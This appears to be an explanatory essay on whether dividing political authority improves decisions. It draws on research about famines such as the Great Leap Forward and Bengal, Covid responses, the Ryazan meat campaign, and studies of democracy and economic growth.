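When approving a bad project and rejecting a good one are equally harmful, a second reviewer adds nothing, whether one approval is enough or both are required. It is better to let either reviewer approve when bad projects do little harm, as with small business loans, and to require both when they do great harm, as with launching a missile. For the same reason, it is dangerous when any one of many actors could do something catastrophic. Choosing the wrong rule is worse than having one reviewer. Three reviewers deciding by majority vote do better than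 one for both kinds of project, as Condorcet would have expected, provided they don't make the same mistakes.

New ideas often need a second chance because experts find them hard to judge. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, notes that almost all the major office-equipment companies failed to see a market for photocopying, and that Xerox was the exception. If there had been only one company, the idea might have died. A ruler who must approve everything important is like that single company, and officials who filter proposals before he sees them make his government a hierarchy with several levels.

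Dividing authority also makes results less variable. Sah compares a country to a fortune divided among investment managers whose ability nobody can judge well beforehand. Splitting the fortune equally among 25 equally uncertain managers, who succeed or fail independently, gives the same expected return as giving it all to one manager, but a fifth of the standard deviation. A centralised country may get a brilliant ruler or a ruinous one, whose damage can last for many years after him. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, also found that the quality of managers varies more over time when fewer people choose them, because a poor judge of character with many posts to fill makes many poor appointments.

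Sah grants that a centralized country, with one important post to fill, will take more care in filling it. He doubts that this is enough, because candidates learn to pass whatever test the country uses and the abilities it needs change faster than the test. But his comparison works only for decisions that a country can divide, so it doesn't cover going to war, which commits the whole country.

### Finding and undoing mistakes

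Even if many people decide no better than one person at first, they may correct bad decisions sooner. Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that political thinkers should worry less about who ought to rule and more about how to stop bad rulers from doing too much harm.

Parallel experiments are one method. If a school reform has a 20% chance of working and ten regions each try a different one, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and the other regions can copy it. This requires honest results and a willingness to copy. A central government can run such trials too, but it decides which ones to allow and whether anyone hears about the failures. (Regions and firms may also know things that the centre doesn't, which is a separate argument.)

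Open criticism has an advantage over voting because one person with evidence can expose a flaw without needing a majority. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance of noticing the flaw in a plan. If they look independently, five advisers will find it about 5% of the time, and 300 members of the public about 95% of the time. But somebody with the power to change the plan must be able to tell a sound objection from the many foolish ones.

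Being able to remove leaders helps even if a country is bad at choosing them. Suppose half of all new leaders are bad, and every four years voters remove a bad leader with probability 0.7 and a good one with probability 0.3. In the long run, the country has a good leader 70% of the time. If voters decided by tossing a coin, the figure would be 50%, the same as among new leaders. But even with the coin, only about 6% of bad leaders would reach a fifth term, whereas a country without elections would keep all of them until they died or fell from power. Random removal therefore limits the worst outcomes, but it doesn't improve the average because it removes good leaders just as often as bad ones.

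### Ignorant and biased voters

Most citizens know little about policy, but an electorate can still choose well if their errors cancel out, as defenders of democracy used to argue they do. Suppose that 900,000 of a million voters guess at random and the other 100,000 know which candidate is better. The guessers split almost evenly, so the informed minority decides the election. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters' errors are not random. If 56% of the guessers choose the worse candidate, that candidate gets 504,000 votes and wins.

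Caplan's main evidence was a 1996 survey that put the same questions to about 1,500 Americans and 250 economists. The public was much more hostile to trade and immigration and more pessimistic about the economy, and most of the gap remained after he adjusted for differences such as income and ideology. He argued that because one vote is so unlikely to decide an election, people can hold comforting false beliefs with almost no consequences for themselves. His critics reply that economists can share errors too, so a gap between them and the public doesn't prove who is wrong.

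In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels questioned whether elections reliably remove bad leaders. They argued that people vote mainly according to their social identities, and that when they do judge a government's record, they give too much weight to the last few months and blame it for events it couldn't control. Their best-known example is a fall in Woodrow Wilson's vote in New Jersey beach towns after shark attacks in 1916. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later reanalysed this case and found little evidence that the attacks affected the vote. The wider criticism doesn't depend on this case, and if it is right, the probabilities in the example above are closer to 0.5 each than to 0.7 and 0.3.

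In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan proposed considering forms of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, such as extra votes for people who pass a test of basic political knowledge. David Estlund had already objected that nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who is competent, so those excluded could fairly refuse to be ruled by the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that excluding people without degrees, for example, might make the electorate less competent. The party in power would also have a strong interest in writing the test.

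Voters can manage with less knowledge than these critics demand, because they can follow parties and groups they trust, leave the details to representatives, and notice a depression or a lost war without understanding its causes. These shortcuts work badly for slow or technical problems. But neither Caplan, who would leave more to markets, nor Brennan recommends a dictator. A test of knowledge might select better voters, but a struggle for power selects people who are good at winning it. The previous section gave reasons to expect that those people will then choose weak advisers.

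### Vetoes and short horizons

George Tsebelis, a political scientist, defined a veto player in *Veto Players* (2002) as anyone whose agreement is necessary to change a policy. If three parties must all agree on the defence budget and want to spend 20, 50 and 80 billion, a budget anywhere between 20 and 80 cannot change, because the first party blocks any increase and the third blocks any cut. Adding a fourth party that wants 60 makes no difference, but adding one that wants 100 extends the range to 100. In eighteenth-century Poland, where a single deputy could break up a session of parliament, only one session passed any laws during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III.

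Like the hierarchy in the table, this arrangement blocks good reforms as well as bad ones. It also makes old mistakes hard to undo, because repealing a law takes the same agreement as passing it. Sah adds that waiting for other people's decisions does more harm when conditions change quickly.

Defenders of democracy answer that a country can choose how many veto players to have. A British government with a secure majority faces few, and voters can still remove it. Vetoes are also less of an obstacle in an emergency that everyone recognises. If a threat makes each of the three parties want 50 billion more, they will all accept a rise from 40 to at least 70. Agreement is harder when one party doesn't believe in the threat. Legislatures can prepare for some of these cases by granting emergency powers that expire unless legislators vote to renew them.

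Elections also encourage politicians to favour benefits that arrive before the next vote. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparing for disasters, although they estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Democracies partly reduce this problem by giving some decisions to unelected bodies, as Britain does with interest rates. Parties also have some reason to protect a reputation that must outlast their current leader. These remedies are patchy, and voters can undo them. How far ahead an autocrat plans depends on how safe he feels. One who expects a coup next year has less reason to build flood defences than a president with three years left. A secure autocrat can wait decades for the benefits, but may also stick with a failing plan for just as long.

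## Do unaccountable governments make more disastrous mistakes?

The best-known evidence that unaccountable governments make more disastrous mistakes comes from famines. The economist Amartya Sen has argued since the early 1980s that no major famine has ever struck a functioning democracy with a free press. His main example is India. Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, and India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947, although its harvests have failed several times. China was about as poor as India in the late 1950s, but between 16.5 and 45 million of its people died in the famine of 1959–61.

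Sen argued that a free press finds out about hunger early, so the government knows where to send help, and that elections give politicians a reason to send it. He thought this was usually enough to prevent famine because a famine rarely threatens more than a small part of the population. A government can protect those people cheaply, for example by paying them to build roads so that they can buy food.

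Past famines show what can happen when a government faces publicity but little pressure from voters. In Ireland in the 1840s, British newspapers reported the starvation at length and Parliament debated it, but hardly any of the starving could vote, and the government wound down much of its relief while people were still dying. About a million people died. In Bengal, the colonial authorities played down the famine until *The Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, printed photographs of the dying in August 1943. Large-scale relief followed within months, although the officials responsible faced no election. Publicity can therefore help without votes, but Ireland suggests it often won't be enough.

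In a 2002 study, Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess tested both mechanisms within India, using records from 16 states between 1958 and 1992. When food production fell or floods damaged crops, state governments distributed more food and relief where more people read newspapers and where elections were more competitive. These states shared a constitution, so comparing them avoids many of the differences between India and China.

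### Counterexamples and chronic hunger

Critics of Sen point to food crises under elected governments. Death rates rose during the drought of 1966–67 in the Indian state of Bihar, though scholars disagree about how much. In Malawi in 2002, hundreds or perhaps thousands of people died after the government sold its grain reserve. In Niger in 2005, many children died of malnutrition while the president, Mamadou Tandja, who had won re-election the year before, dismissed talk of famine as propaganda. Sen's defenders can reply that these democracies weren't functioning or that these famines weren't major, but giving that reply to every counterexample makes his claim true by definition. The evidence still supports the weaker claim that no elected government has let millions of its own voters starve, although some have failed to prevent thousands of deaths in food crises.

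The absence of famines in democracies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because few poor countries were democracies for most of the twentieth century. If democracies made up a tenth of the countries poor enough to have a famine, and the type of regime made no difference, the chance that twenty major famines would all happen outside democracies would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Democratic India is so large that many of its regions could have had their own famines, so the evidence that democracy prevents famine is stronger than this calculation suggests.

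Indian democracy has done much less about ordinary hunger. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Sen compared India's normal death rate with China's and found 3.9 million extra deaths a year in India. At that rate, India had as many extra deaths every eight years as China did in its great famine. The problem has shrunk but persists. A national survey of 2019–21 found that 35.5% of Indian children under five were too short for their age, a sign of long-term undernourishment. Newspapers report sudden famines but not children growing slightly too slowly, and politicians lose few votes over chronic undernourishment. China's government might well look better than India's if judged by average deaths over several decades, but India's looks better if judged by each country's worst years.

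### The Great Leap Forward

In 1957 Mao Zedong invited criticism of the Communist Party and then punished the people who offered it. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) reports that the party branded nearly half a million people as "rightists". In 83 counties with suitable records, government officials made up 60% of the victims on average, and criticism of how the state collected grain was one of the main offences. The remaining officials then had to carry out the Great Leap Forward, which Mao launched in 1958 to raise farm and factory output very quickly. They forced peasants into communes, moved farm workers into industry and tried new farming methods that ruined crops.

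Local leaders competed to announce record harvests, which they called "satellites". Their combined reports overstated the national grain harvest by 88% in 1958 and 59% in 1959. The state claimed most of the grain that communes didn't need for food and seed, so an official who had invented a surplus had to supply grain to match it. Between 1957 and 1959, the amount of grain the state took rose by 40% while output fell by 13%.

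When the grain didn't appear, officials accused the peasants of hiding it. Bernstein (2013), reviewing *The Great Famine in China, 1958–1962*, a collection of party documents edited by Zhou Xun, reports that the leaders of Shizhu County in Sichuan tortured their subordinates to make them find hidden grain. The subordinates then went home and tortured villagers. One commune's party secretary announced that any official who didn't take part in the beatings was a rightist. Death rates in that commune ranged from 20% to 50%.

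Some people tried to tell the leaders in Beijing about the famine, but the documents include six cases in which local authorities intercepted letters to Mao or to higher party committees. In Guizhou, a county secretary had the police hold back a hundred letters. One was from a propaganda official who described false harvest figures and mass starvation, and the party sent him to hard labour. Villagers in Shizhu walked to other counties to post their complaints. Among the top leaders, only the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, is known to have raised the possibility of famine, at a meeting in Lushan in July 1959. Mao dismissed him and started another purge, in which the party labelled 3.65 million officials as rightists. The party later concluded that 70% of them had done nothing to deserve the label.

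Peng spoke in July, and the state collected grain in October and November, so the leaders still had time to lower the quotas. Instead the state seized 39.7% of the crop that season, and kept 28% after selling some back to the countryside. Deaths peaked in the spring of 1960. The government didn't respond systematically until that summer, when it sent workers back to the farms and again let families cook for themselves and grow a few sweet potatoes. In October Mao received a report that hunger and violence had killed 1.05 million people in Xinyang prefecture alone. The report shocked him, and he blamed lower officials. The government didn't send large amounts of grain to the villages or start importing more grain than it exported until 1961.

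Mao's ignorance explains part of this delay, but he knew a good deal about the shortages. In April 1958 the party's central office circulated telephone reports of serious food shortages in 16 provinces. That October Mao was concerned that 40,000 people had starved in Yunnan, and the following spring he worried about 25.2 million people at risk. Bernstein argues in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006) that by late 1958 Mao understood that pressure on officials was causing peasants' deaths, and that he wilfully revived the same policies after his clash with Peng.

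Mao also remarked in March 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Some scholars take this as proof that he accepted mass death. Bernstein thinks Mao was exaggerating, as he often did, and Anthony Garnaut, another historian of the famine, argues that Mao was talking about cancelling half of the country's industrial projects. Bernstein's reading fits better with Mao's concern about Yunnan, but it still leaves Mao responsible for ignoring what he had already learned.

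### How much did quotas, fear and ambition contribute?

Economists and political scientists have tried to measure how many of the deaths each cause explains. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) uses official figures for 19 provinces to calculate that the countryside still had 2,329 calories per person per day after the state had taken its share of the 1959 harvest. The paper puts the minimum for survival at 804 calories, which seems low, but the average supply also exceeded the 1,871 it allows for heavy labour and healthy children. If these figures are right, the countryside as a whole had enough food, but particular places had too little. Surprisingly, death rates were higher in provinces that grew more grain per person, a pattern that appeared only during the famine.

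They blame rigid grain quotas and illustrate the problem with an invented country. Two farming regions and a city need 100 tonnes of grain each. Region A normally grows 250 tonnes and region B 170, but one year in five both harvests fall by 20%. The planners can't measure a harvest in time to adjust, so they base the quotas on each region's average harvest and take 106 tonnes from A and 29 from B every year. In a bad year, A grows 200 tonnes and keeps 94, while B grows 136 and keeps 107. People in A, the most fertile region, go hungry because they are 6 tonnes short, even though the country has 336 tonnes and needs only 300.

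To test this explanation, Meng and colleagues needed harvest figures that officials hadn't falsified, so they estimated each province's output from its weather, soil, land area and rural population. Beijing often took more than a year to verify a harvest, so they used output two years earlier, and the growth before that, to estimate what the planners would have expected. More people died where the harvest fell further below expectations. By their calculation, which they describe as crude, the fixed quotas account for 32–43% of the famine deaths. That figure depends on how accurately they estimated the planners' expectations.

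This part of the disaster could have happened even if every official had been honest. But dishonesty may help explain why the quotas were rigid. Local officials sometimes hid part of the harvest to keep it and sometimes overstated its size to win promotion. A quota that ignored their reports gave them less reason to do either. Rigid quotas also don't explain why the leaders ignored Peng.

To look for the effect of fear, researchers He and Wu counted the victims of the 1957 purge in about 1,400 counties. They then compared how grain seizures and deaths changed during the Great Leap Forward in counties with many victims and counties with few. The middle half of counties had between 55 and 226 victims. Moving from the bottom to the top of that range is associated with an 11 percentage point higher chance that the state left villagers with less than a basic ration, and with a rise in the death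 rate in a famine year from 26 to 28 per thousand. Officials in heavily purged counties were also more likely to exaggerate their harvests. Fear therefore seems to have made the famine worse, but the normal death rate was 10 to 13 per thousand, so two extra deaths per thousand are a small part of the total increase. The true effect may be larger, since about a third of the counties they studied published no number of victims.

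He and Wu's data also make the famine less puzzling than Meng and colleagues suggest. In the counties He and Wu studied, the average grain left to each person during the famine fell below 165 kilograms a year, or about 1,620 calories a day by Meng and colleagues' conversion. That is twice what Meng and colleagues treat as the minimum for survival but less than people doing heavy work need, so a general shortage may have mattered more than they allow.

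Death rates differed widely between provinces under the same ruler. In 1960, 68.6 people per thousand died in Anhui and 12.3 in Shaanxi. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, attributed some of the variation to the ambition of provincial leaders who were alternate members of the party's Central Committee and could still hope for the privileges of full membership. Their provinces had an excess procurement ratio about 3% higher than provinces led by full members, and an excess death rate about 1.1 per thousand higher. The leader's rank alone seemed to explain 16.83% of excess deaths.

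Those numbers are no longer safe to rely on. In 2023 the editors of the *American Political Science Review*, which published them, issued an *Expression of Concern* because the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. The original data are unavailable, so nobody can simply rerun the analysis. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) used a better method. It compared leaders who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, since they should have been similar in other ways. The gap in procurement was three times as large near the line as among all members. This supports the argument about ambition, but the same scholar made both claims and others dispute them.

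### The Ryazan meat campaign

Officials can also cause a disaster by delivering what the ruler asked for. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared that his country would soon overtake the United States in meat production per person. Alexei Larionov, who ran the party in the Ryazan region south-east of Moscow, pledged to deliver 150,000 tonnes of meat in 1959, three times as much as the year before. His officials slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock, took animals from peasants and bought more in other regions. In December Larionov announced that he had kept his promise and received one of the country's highest honours. He pledged 180,000 tonnes for 1960. With most of the herds gone, the region delivered about 30,000, and Larionov killed himself that autumn.

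No famine followed in Ryazan, and the truth came out within a year because the region had run out of animals. Elected governments have trouble with targets too. When English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival, some kept people waiting in ambulances outside so that the four hours wouldn't start. Researchers and journalists reported this while it was happening, whereas the Soviet press had held up Ryazan as a model for other regions.

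### Covid-19

The Covid-19 pandemic put nearly every government through a similar test at about the same time. China responded badly at first. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates about a dangerous new pneumonia, and four days later the police made him sign a statement that he had spread false rumours. For more than a week in January, while officials held their annual political meetings, Wuhan reported no new cases. After the SARS epidemic of 2003 China had built a computer system that let hospitals report outbreaks directly to Beijing, but local officials interfered with it. In Taiwan, a democracy, a health official saw Li's warning on an online forum and had passengers from Wuhan inspected starting on 31 December.

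Beijing locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020. Shengjie Lai and colleagues later used a model to estimate that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had acted a week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had acted three weeks earlier. No government could have been sure of the danger in the first days of January. The response did work once it began. According to death registries that Chinese researchers analysed in 2021, the country outside Wuhan had slightly fewer deaths than normal in the first three months of 2020. Most Chinese people then lived fairly normally for much of the next two years, while the virus killed millions elsewhere.

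The government kept the same "zero-Covid" policy after conditions had changed. By 2022 the Omicron variant spread too easily for lockdowns to stop it for long, and Shanghai confined most of its 25 million people to their homes for about two months. Officials put less effort into vaccinating old people, and in November only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. After protests in several cities, the government dropped most restrictions on 7 December, at the start of winter and with little preparation. It reported about 60,000 deaths in hospital over the next five weeks. Hong Xiao and colleagues used obituaries published by three universities and data on internet searches to estimate that there were 1.87 million more deaths than normal in December and January. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 0.7 to 4.4 million.

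Even so, China may have lost a smaller share of its people than many democracies. The central estimate for China is about 130 deaths per 100,000 people. The World Health Organization's estimates of excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 imply about 280 per 100,000 in the United States and about 870 in Peru, which held a competitive presidential election in the middle of the pandemic. But Australia and New Zealand, also democracies, had fewer deaths than normal in those two years. Individual governments' decisions explain some of this range, as do wealth, luck and geography, since islands can close their borders more easily. In April 2021, as India's second wave grew, Prime Minister Narendra Modi was addressing crowded election rallies, so for a few weeks the electoral incentive that Sen thought would protect voters was putting them at risk.

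Excess deaths are a better measure than reported Covid deaths because governments tested and counted so differently. India reported about 480,000 Covid deaths for 2020 and 2021, while the World Health Organization estimated 4.7 million excess deaths, a figure the Indian government rejected. The choice of measure can reverse a study's conclusion. Yusuke Narita and Ayumi Sudo, who used reported deaths, concluded in 2021 that democracy had caused more deaths in the first year of the pandemic. In 2022, Vageesh Jain and colleagues compared excess mortality in 78 countries and found that more democratic countries had done better. Their result deserves more weight, but it is a correlation, and such studies have to leave out countries that don't publish reliable death records. A *Lancet* study of 177 countries found fewer infections where people trusted their government and one another, which neither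 democracy nor its absence guarantees.

### Disasters that nobody counted

The Great Leap Forward and Ryazan are famous because they went so wrong, while a dictator who hears about a poor harvest and lowers the quotas attracts little attention from historians. If three-quarters of the worst disasters on a list happened in autocracies, this would be evidence against autocracy only if autocracies made up much less than three-quarters of the countries exposed to the same dangers. Closed regimes also hide their failures, which makes autocracies look better than they are. Estimates of the death toll from China's famine still differ by almost 30 million, and researchers can estimate it at all partly because later Chinese governments published population figures.

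Better tests start with a danger whose size doesn't depend on who governs, such as an earthquake, and compare how many people die under different governments. Using data on 73 countries, Matthew Kahn found in 2005 that democracies and richer countries suffered fewer deaths from natural disasters. If autocracies under-report deaths, the real difference between them and democracies is larger than he found. In 2009, Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer made a similar comparison for food crises and also found lower mortality in democracies. They argued, however, that even an elected government may have little reason to act when a famine threatens only a small part of the population. This is nearly the reverse of Sen's point that small numbers make rescue cheap. Both could be right, because rescuing a small group may cost little but also win few votes.

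The best-supported claim is that disasters last longer under unaccountable governments. Democracies also make terrible first decisions, and their results in the pandemic varied too much to predict a country's death toll from its form of government. But a government that let its own voters starve for a year after learning of the famine would face newspapers, opponents and an election, and no clear case of a democracy doing this has been found. The evidence is much weaker for slow harms such as undernourishment, and for people who can't vote, as in colonial Ireland.

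Unaccountable governments don't usually cause famines either. The party that ruled China in 1959 still rules it, and China has had no famine since the early 1960s. The party cut the state's share of the harvest from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% by 1965 and never again tried the most extreme policies of the Great Leap Forward. China's leaders corrected their mistake without an election, but by then it had killed tens of millions of people. They told survivors to blame the weather and corrupt local officials.

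## Do decentralised systems do better economically?

The party that ruled China during the famine later oversaw one of the fastest rises in income in history, with official growth close to 10% a year for the three decades after 1978. Many people have concluded that a capable autocracy can manage an economy better than a democracy. Growth is a useful test because it reflects thousands of decisions about schools, roads, taxes and trade, although it also depends on geography, luck and the price of oil.

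Democracies are, on average, much richer than other countries. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) covers 175 countries between 1960 and 2010, and income per person averaged $8,149 in the democracies and $2,074 in the rest. This gap alone is weak evidence that democracy makes countries richer, because rich countries may find it easier to stay democratic, or something older, such as colonial history, may have made some countries both rich and democratic. A better test is whether a country that becomes a democracy then grows faster than it otherwise would have.

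### The average effect of democracy

Autocracies often fall during recessions, which can make democracy's economic effect look better or worse than it is. Suppose a country's income drops from 100 to 90, the dictator resigns, and income returns to 100 over the next five years. A researcher who compares growth before and after the resignation will credit democracy with an ordinary recovery, while one who compares the country's income with that of a neighbour that had no recession will blame democracy for a slump that began under the dictator.

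Acemoglu and colleagues therefore compared countries that democratised with countries that had similar recent incomes but remained autocracies. In their preferred model, a country's income depends on its income in each of the previous four years and on whether it is a democracy. The model also includes a constant for each country, to account for fixed features such as geography, and one for each year, to account for worldwide booms and slumps.

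By this estimate, democracy raises income per person by about 0.79% in the first year. Most of that gain carries over into later years, and democracy keeps adding to it. The coefficients on past income sum to 0.963, so the total gain approaches 0.787 / (1 − 0.963), or about 21%. After 25 years the gain is 16.9%, or about 0.6 percentage points of extra growth a year. The standard error of the 25-year estimate is 5.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6.5% to 27%.

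The model's estimate could still be wrong if countries tend to democratise when their prospects are improving for reasons that don't show up in past income. To deal with this, the economists used the fact that democracy spreads in regional waves, as it did in Eastern Europe after 1989. A wave makes a country more likely to democratise whatever its own prospects are. With this method, they estimated a gain of about 25% over 25 years, but the method is valid only if the wave doesn't affect the economy in some other way, for example by opening up trade with the neighbours.

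Earlier researchers had mostly found no economic benefit from democracy. The economist Robert Barro wrote in 1997 that more political rights had no effect on growth, and a 2005 review by John Gerring and colleagues judged the effect over the previous fifty years to be "negative or null". Acemoglu and colleagues think many of these studies went wrong by comparing very different countries or by ignoring the slump before democratisation.

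Their own estimate has also been criticised. Eberhardt, in a comment also titled *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, showed that the result was sensitive to dropping a small number of observations. When he let the effect of democracy vary by country and allowed for shocks that hit many countries at once, he still found a positive long-run effect, but it was only about half as large. It seems reasonable to believe that democracy helps growth somewhat, but not to rely on the commonly quoted figure of 20%.

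Acemoglu and colleagues found that the economic gain from democracy was similar in poor and rich countries, though larger where more people had been to secondary school. They found no sign that poor countries need an autocrat until they have developed, as many people think. They found some evidence that democracies grow faster because they invest more, provide more schooling and health care, and have less unrest. But they measured elections and limits on the executive, so their result is much weaker evidence about decentralisation within a democracy.

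### Why growth varies more under autocracy

Raaj Sah's argument about dividing a fortune among many managers implies that centralised countries should have more variable results. Almeida and Ferreira (2002) tested this in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance* and found that growth varied more among autocracies than among democracies, and more over time within each autocracy. Both the best and the worst performers were more likely to be autocracies. According to the Bet On It blog post *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, they found that the variance was 4.5 times as large in dictatorships, which makes the standard deviation about twice as large.

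The economist Dani Rodrik has argued that democracies absorb shocks better. When the oil price jumps or exports collapse, groups with no accepted way to decide who bears the loss may fight over it while the economy gets worse. In a democracy, they can bargain in an elected parliament. Dividing authority also makes sudden changes of policy less likely. *Democracy and Policy Stability* compared government budgets and trade policies over time and found that they were significantly more stable in democracies, and that this stability accounted for a large part of the difference in how much output fluctuates.

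Another explanation is that autocracies depend more on who is in charge. This is hard to test because rulers don't change at random. A recession may bring down a government, for example, and the economy may then recover for reasons unrelated to the new leader. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy. It excluded assassinations, which economic trouble might provoke, and found 57 deaths between 1945 and 2000 with enough data to study.

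For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after. If leaders made no difference, growth would change no more around these deaths than at other times. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, so the difference between two five-year averages would have a variance of 2 × 6² / 5 = 14.4 by chance alone. The variance around leaders' deaths was 31% larger, an excess of about 4.5. If old and new leaders vary equally in quality and their quality is unrelated, each contributes half of the excess, or 2.25, which has a square root of 1.5. A leader one standard deviation better than average therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year.

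The figure was 2.1 points among autocrats, and the effect was strongest where the ruler faced no political parties or legislature. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Jones and Olken also repeated the test as if each leader had died five or six years earlier, and found nothing unusual, which is the result to expect if the method works.

### Betting on one ruler

On average, growth barely changed when an autocrat died, because some successors were better and others worse. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year from his death until 2000. But nobody could have known that Mao's death would bring Deng Xiaoping to power, or that Deng would open the economy to private business.

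Suppose an average autocracy grows by 2% a year. With a ruler one standard deviation above average it grows by 4.1%, and with one equally far below average it shrinks by 0.1%. After twenty years, income is 2.2 times its starting level under the good ruler and slightly below that level under the bad one. The average of these two outcomes is 1.6 times the starting level, compared with 1.5 times under steady growth of 2%. But a citizen who gets only one of these rulers may well prefer the steady 2%.

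This calculation assumes that a ruler's effect lasts, which the economist William Easterly doubts. In *Benevolent Autocrats*, Easterly (2011) looked at later growth in the countries Jones and Olken had studied. About 65% of the gap between a country's growth in the first five years after a ruler's death and the world average disappeared in the next five. But growth over five years depends a lot on luck, which doesn't last. With Jones and Olken's figures, leaders account for 2.25 of the variance of a five-year average and chance for 7.2, so even a permanent effect would leave only about 2.25 / (2.25 + 7.2), or 24%, of the gap. Easterly found that 35% remained, so his test doesn't show that a ruler's effect fades.

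Easterly has a stronger objection to the idea that good and bad dictators explain the whole spread in autocracies' results. In data going back to 1858, growth varied more within an autocrat's time in office than between one autocrat and another, so the same man often presided over both a boom and a slump. Autocracies also tend to be poor, to fight civil wars and to rely on exporting a few commodities, all of which make growth more erratic. Once he accounted for enough of these features, the link between autocracy and volatile growth was no longer reliable. Individual autocrats seem to matter, but they explain only part of the spread.

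### Checking the figures from space

These comparisons mostly rely on growth figures that governments publish about themselves. In 2007 Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, told the American ambassador that China's GDP figures were "man-made". According to a leaked diplomatic cable, he said he preferred to look at electricity use, rail freight and bank lending.

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported GDP growth with the light that satellites record at night, which officials can't easily fake. Places generally get brighter as they get richer. Across 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%, so that a true rate of 2% would be reported as 2.7% (an example from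 the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the same title).

In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, Martinez (2017) found that differences in economic structure, such as industries that use less light, didn't explain the pattern, and neither did urbanisation or electrification. The exaggeration was greater when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth and before elections. In *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, he said it was concentrated in public investment and government consumption. Autocrats mostly left trade figures alone, since other countries record the same trade. This looks much more like deliberate inflation than a difference in how countries use light. The size of the exaggeration is less certain, and researchers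 who let the relation between light and output vary by country get markedly smaller estimates.

Small exaggerations of annual growth add up. A country that reports growth of 8% a year for twenty years claims to have become 4.7 times as rich. If it exaggerated by 35% every year, the true rate was 5.9%, and it became only 3.2 times as rich. That would still be a great success. The 35% figure is also an average and may not fit any particular country. China's rise is visible in its cities, exports and life expectancy, so exaggerated statistics can't explain it away.

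Exaggerated growth figures matter more for comparing average growth than for comparing its spread, because democracy's benefit to average growth is small. Acemoglu and colleagues used official figures. If a country's true growth stays at 2% but it reports 2.7% until it democratises, its reported growth falls by 0.7 points when it stops exaggerating, which is as much as they think democracy adds. Their estimate may therefore be too low. Exaggeration explains only part of the wider spread among autocracies. If every autocracy multiplied its growth rate by 1.35, the variance would rise by a factor of 1.35², or about 1.8, far less than the observed 4.5.

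### The case for the developmental autocrat

In 1960 South Korea was one of the poorest countries in the world. General Park Chung-hee took power in a coup the next year, nationalised the banks and directed cheap loans to firms that met export targets. Firms that kept missing them could lose their credit. In Taiwan, the ruling Nationalist party had fled mainland China and owed nothing to the local landlords, so it forced them to sell land to their tenants. In the Philippines, which held elections, landowners in Congress weakened land reform for decades. Singapore's governing party restricted the press and the opposition, paid officials well, punished corruption and courted foreign companies. Income per person there is now higher than in the United States.

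People who admire these governments argue that they could impose losses on powerful groups, hold down consumption to pay for investment and keep to a plan for decades. They recommend only a particular kind of autocracy, with a disciplined party, capable officials and firms that must compete abroad, so the average record of all dictators, including those who stole from their countries, doesn't refute their argument. Exporting also helps bad news reach the leader. An official can lie to a general about the quality of a factory's goods, but foreign customers will stop ordering if the goods are bad, and Park met exporters and officials every month to go through the results.

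The record only partly supports this account. In the 1970s Park pushed firms into steel, ships and chemicals, which left the country with some world-class companies but also many unused factories, and the economy shrank in 1980. These countries had other advantages too, including good schools and access to the American market. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies in the late 1980s and 1990s and continued to get richer, so at least the later stages of their growth did not require autocracy. North Korea, whose ruler had even more power than Park, became one of the poorest countries in Asia.

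Easterly thinks people who cite these successes confuse two probabilities. He counted the developing countries where, from 1960 to 2008, income per person grew by more than 4% a year and those where it shrank by more than 0.5% a year.

| Developing countries, 1960–2008 | Big success | In between | Big failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies | 9 | 70 | 10 | 89 |
| Democracies | 1 | 12 | 0 | 13 |

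Nine of the ten big successes were autocracies, but only nine of the 89 autocracies (about 10%) were big successes. Slightly more of them were big failures. One of the thirteen democracies (8%) was a big success, and none was a big failure. But with only thirteen democracies, there would have been about a one in five chance of seeing no big failures even if they had run the same risk as the autocracies.

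Readers also hear much more about autocracies whose economies boomed than about those that failed. Easterly found that *The New York Times* published an average of about 42,000 articles on each successful autocracy and 5,700 on each failed one, though China's size must explain some of this gap.

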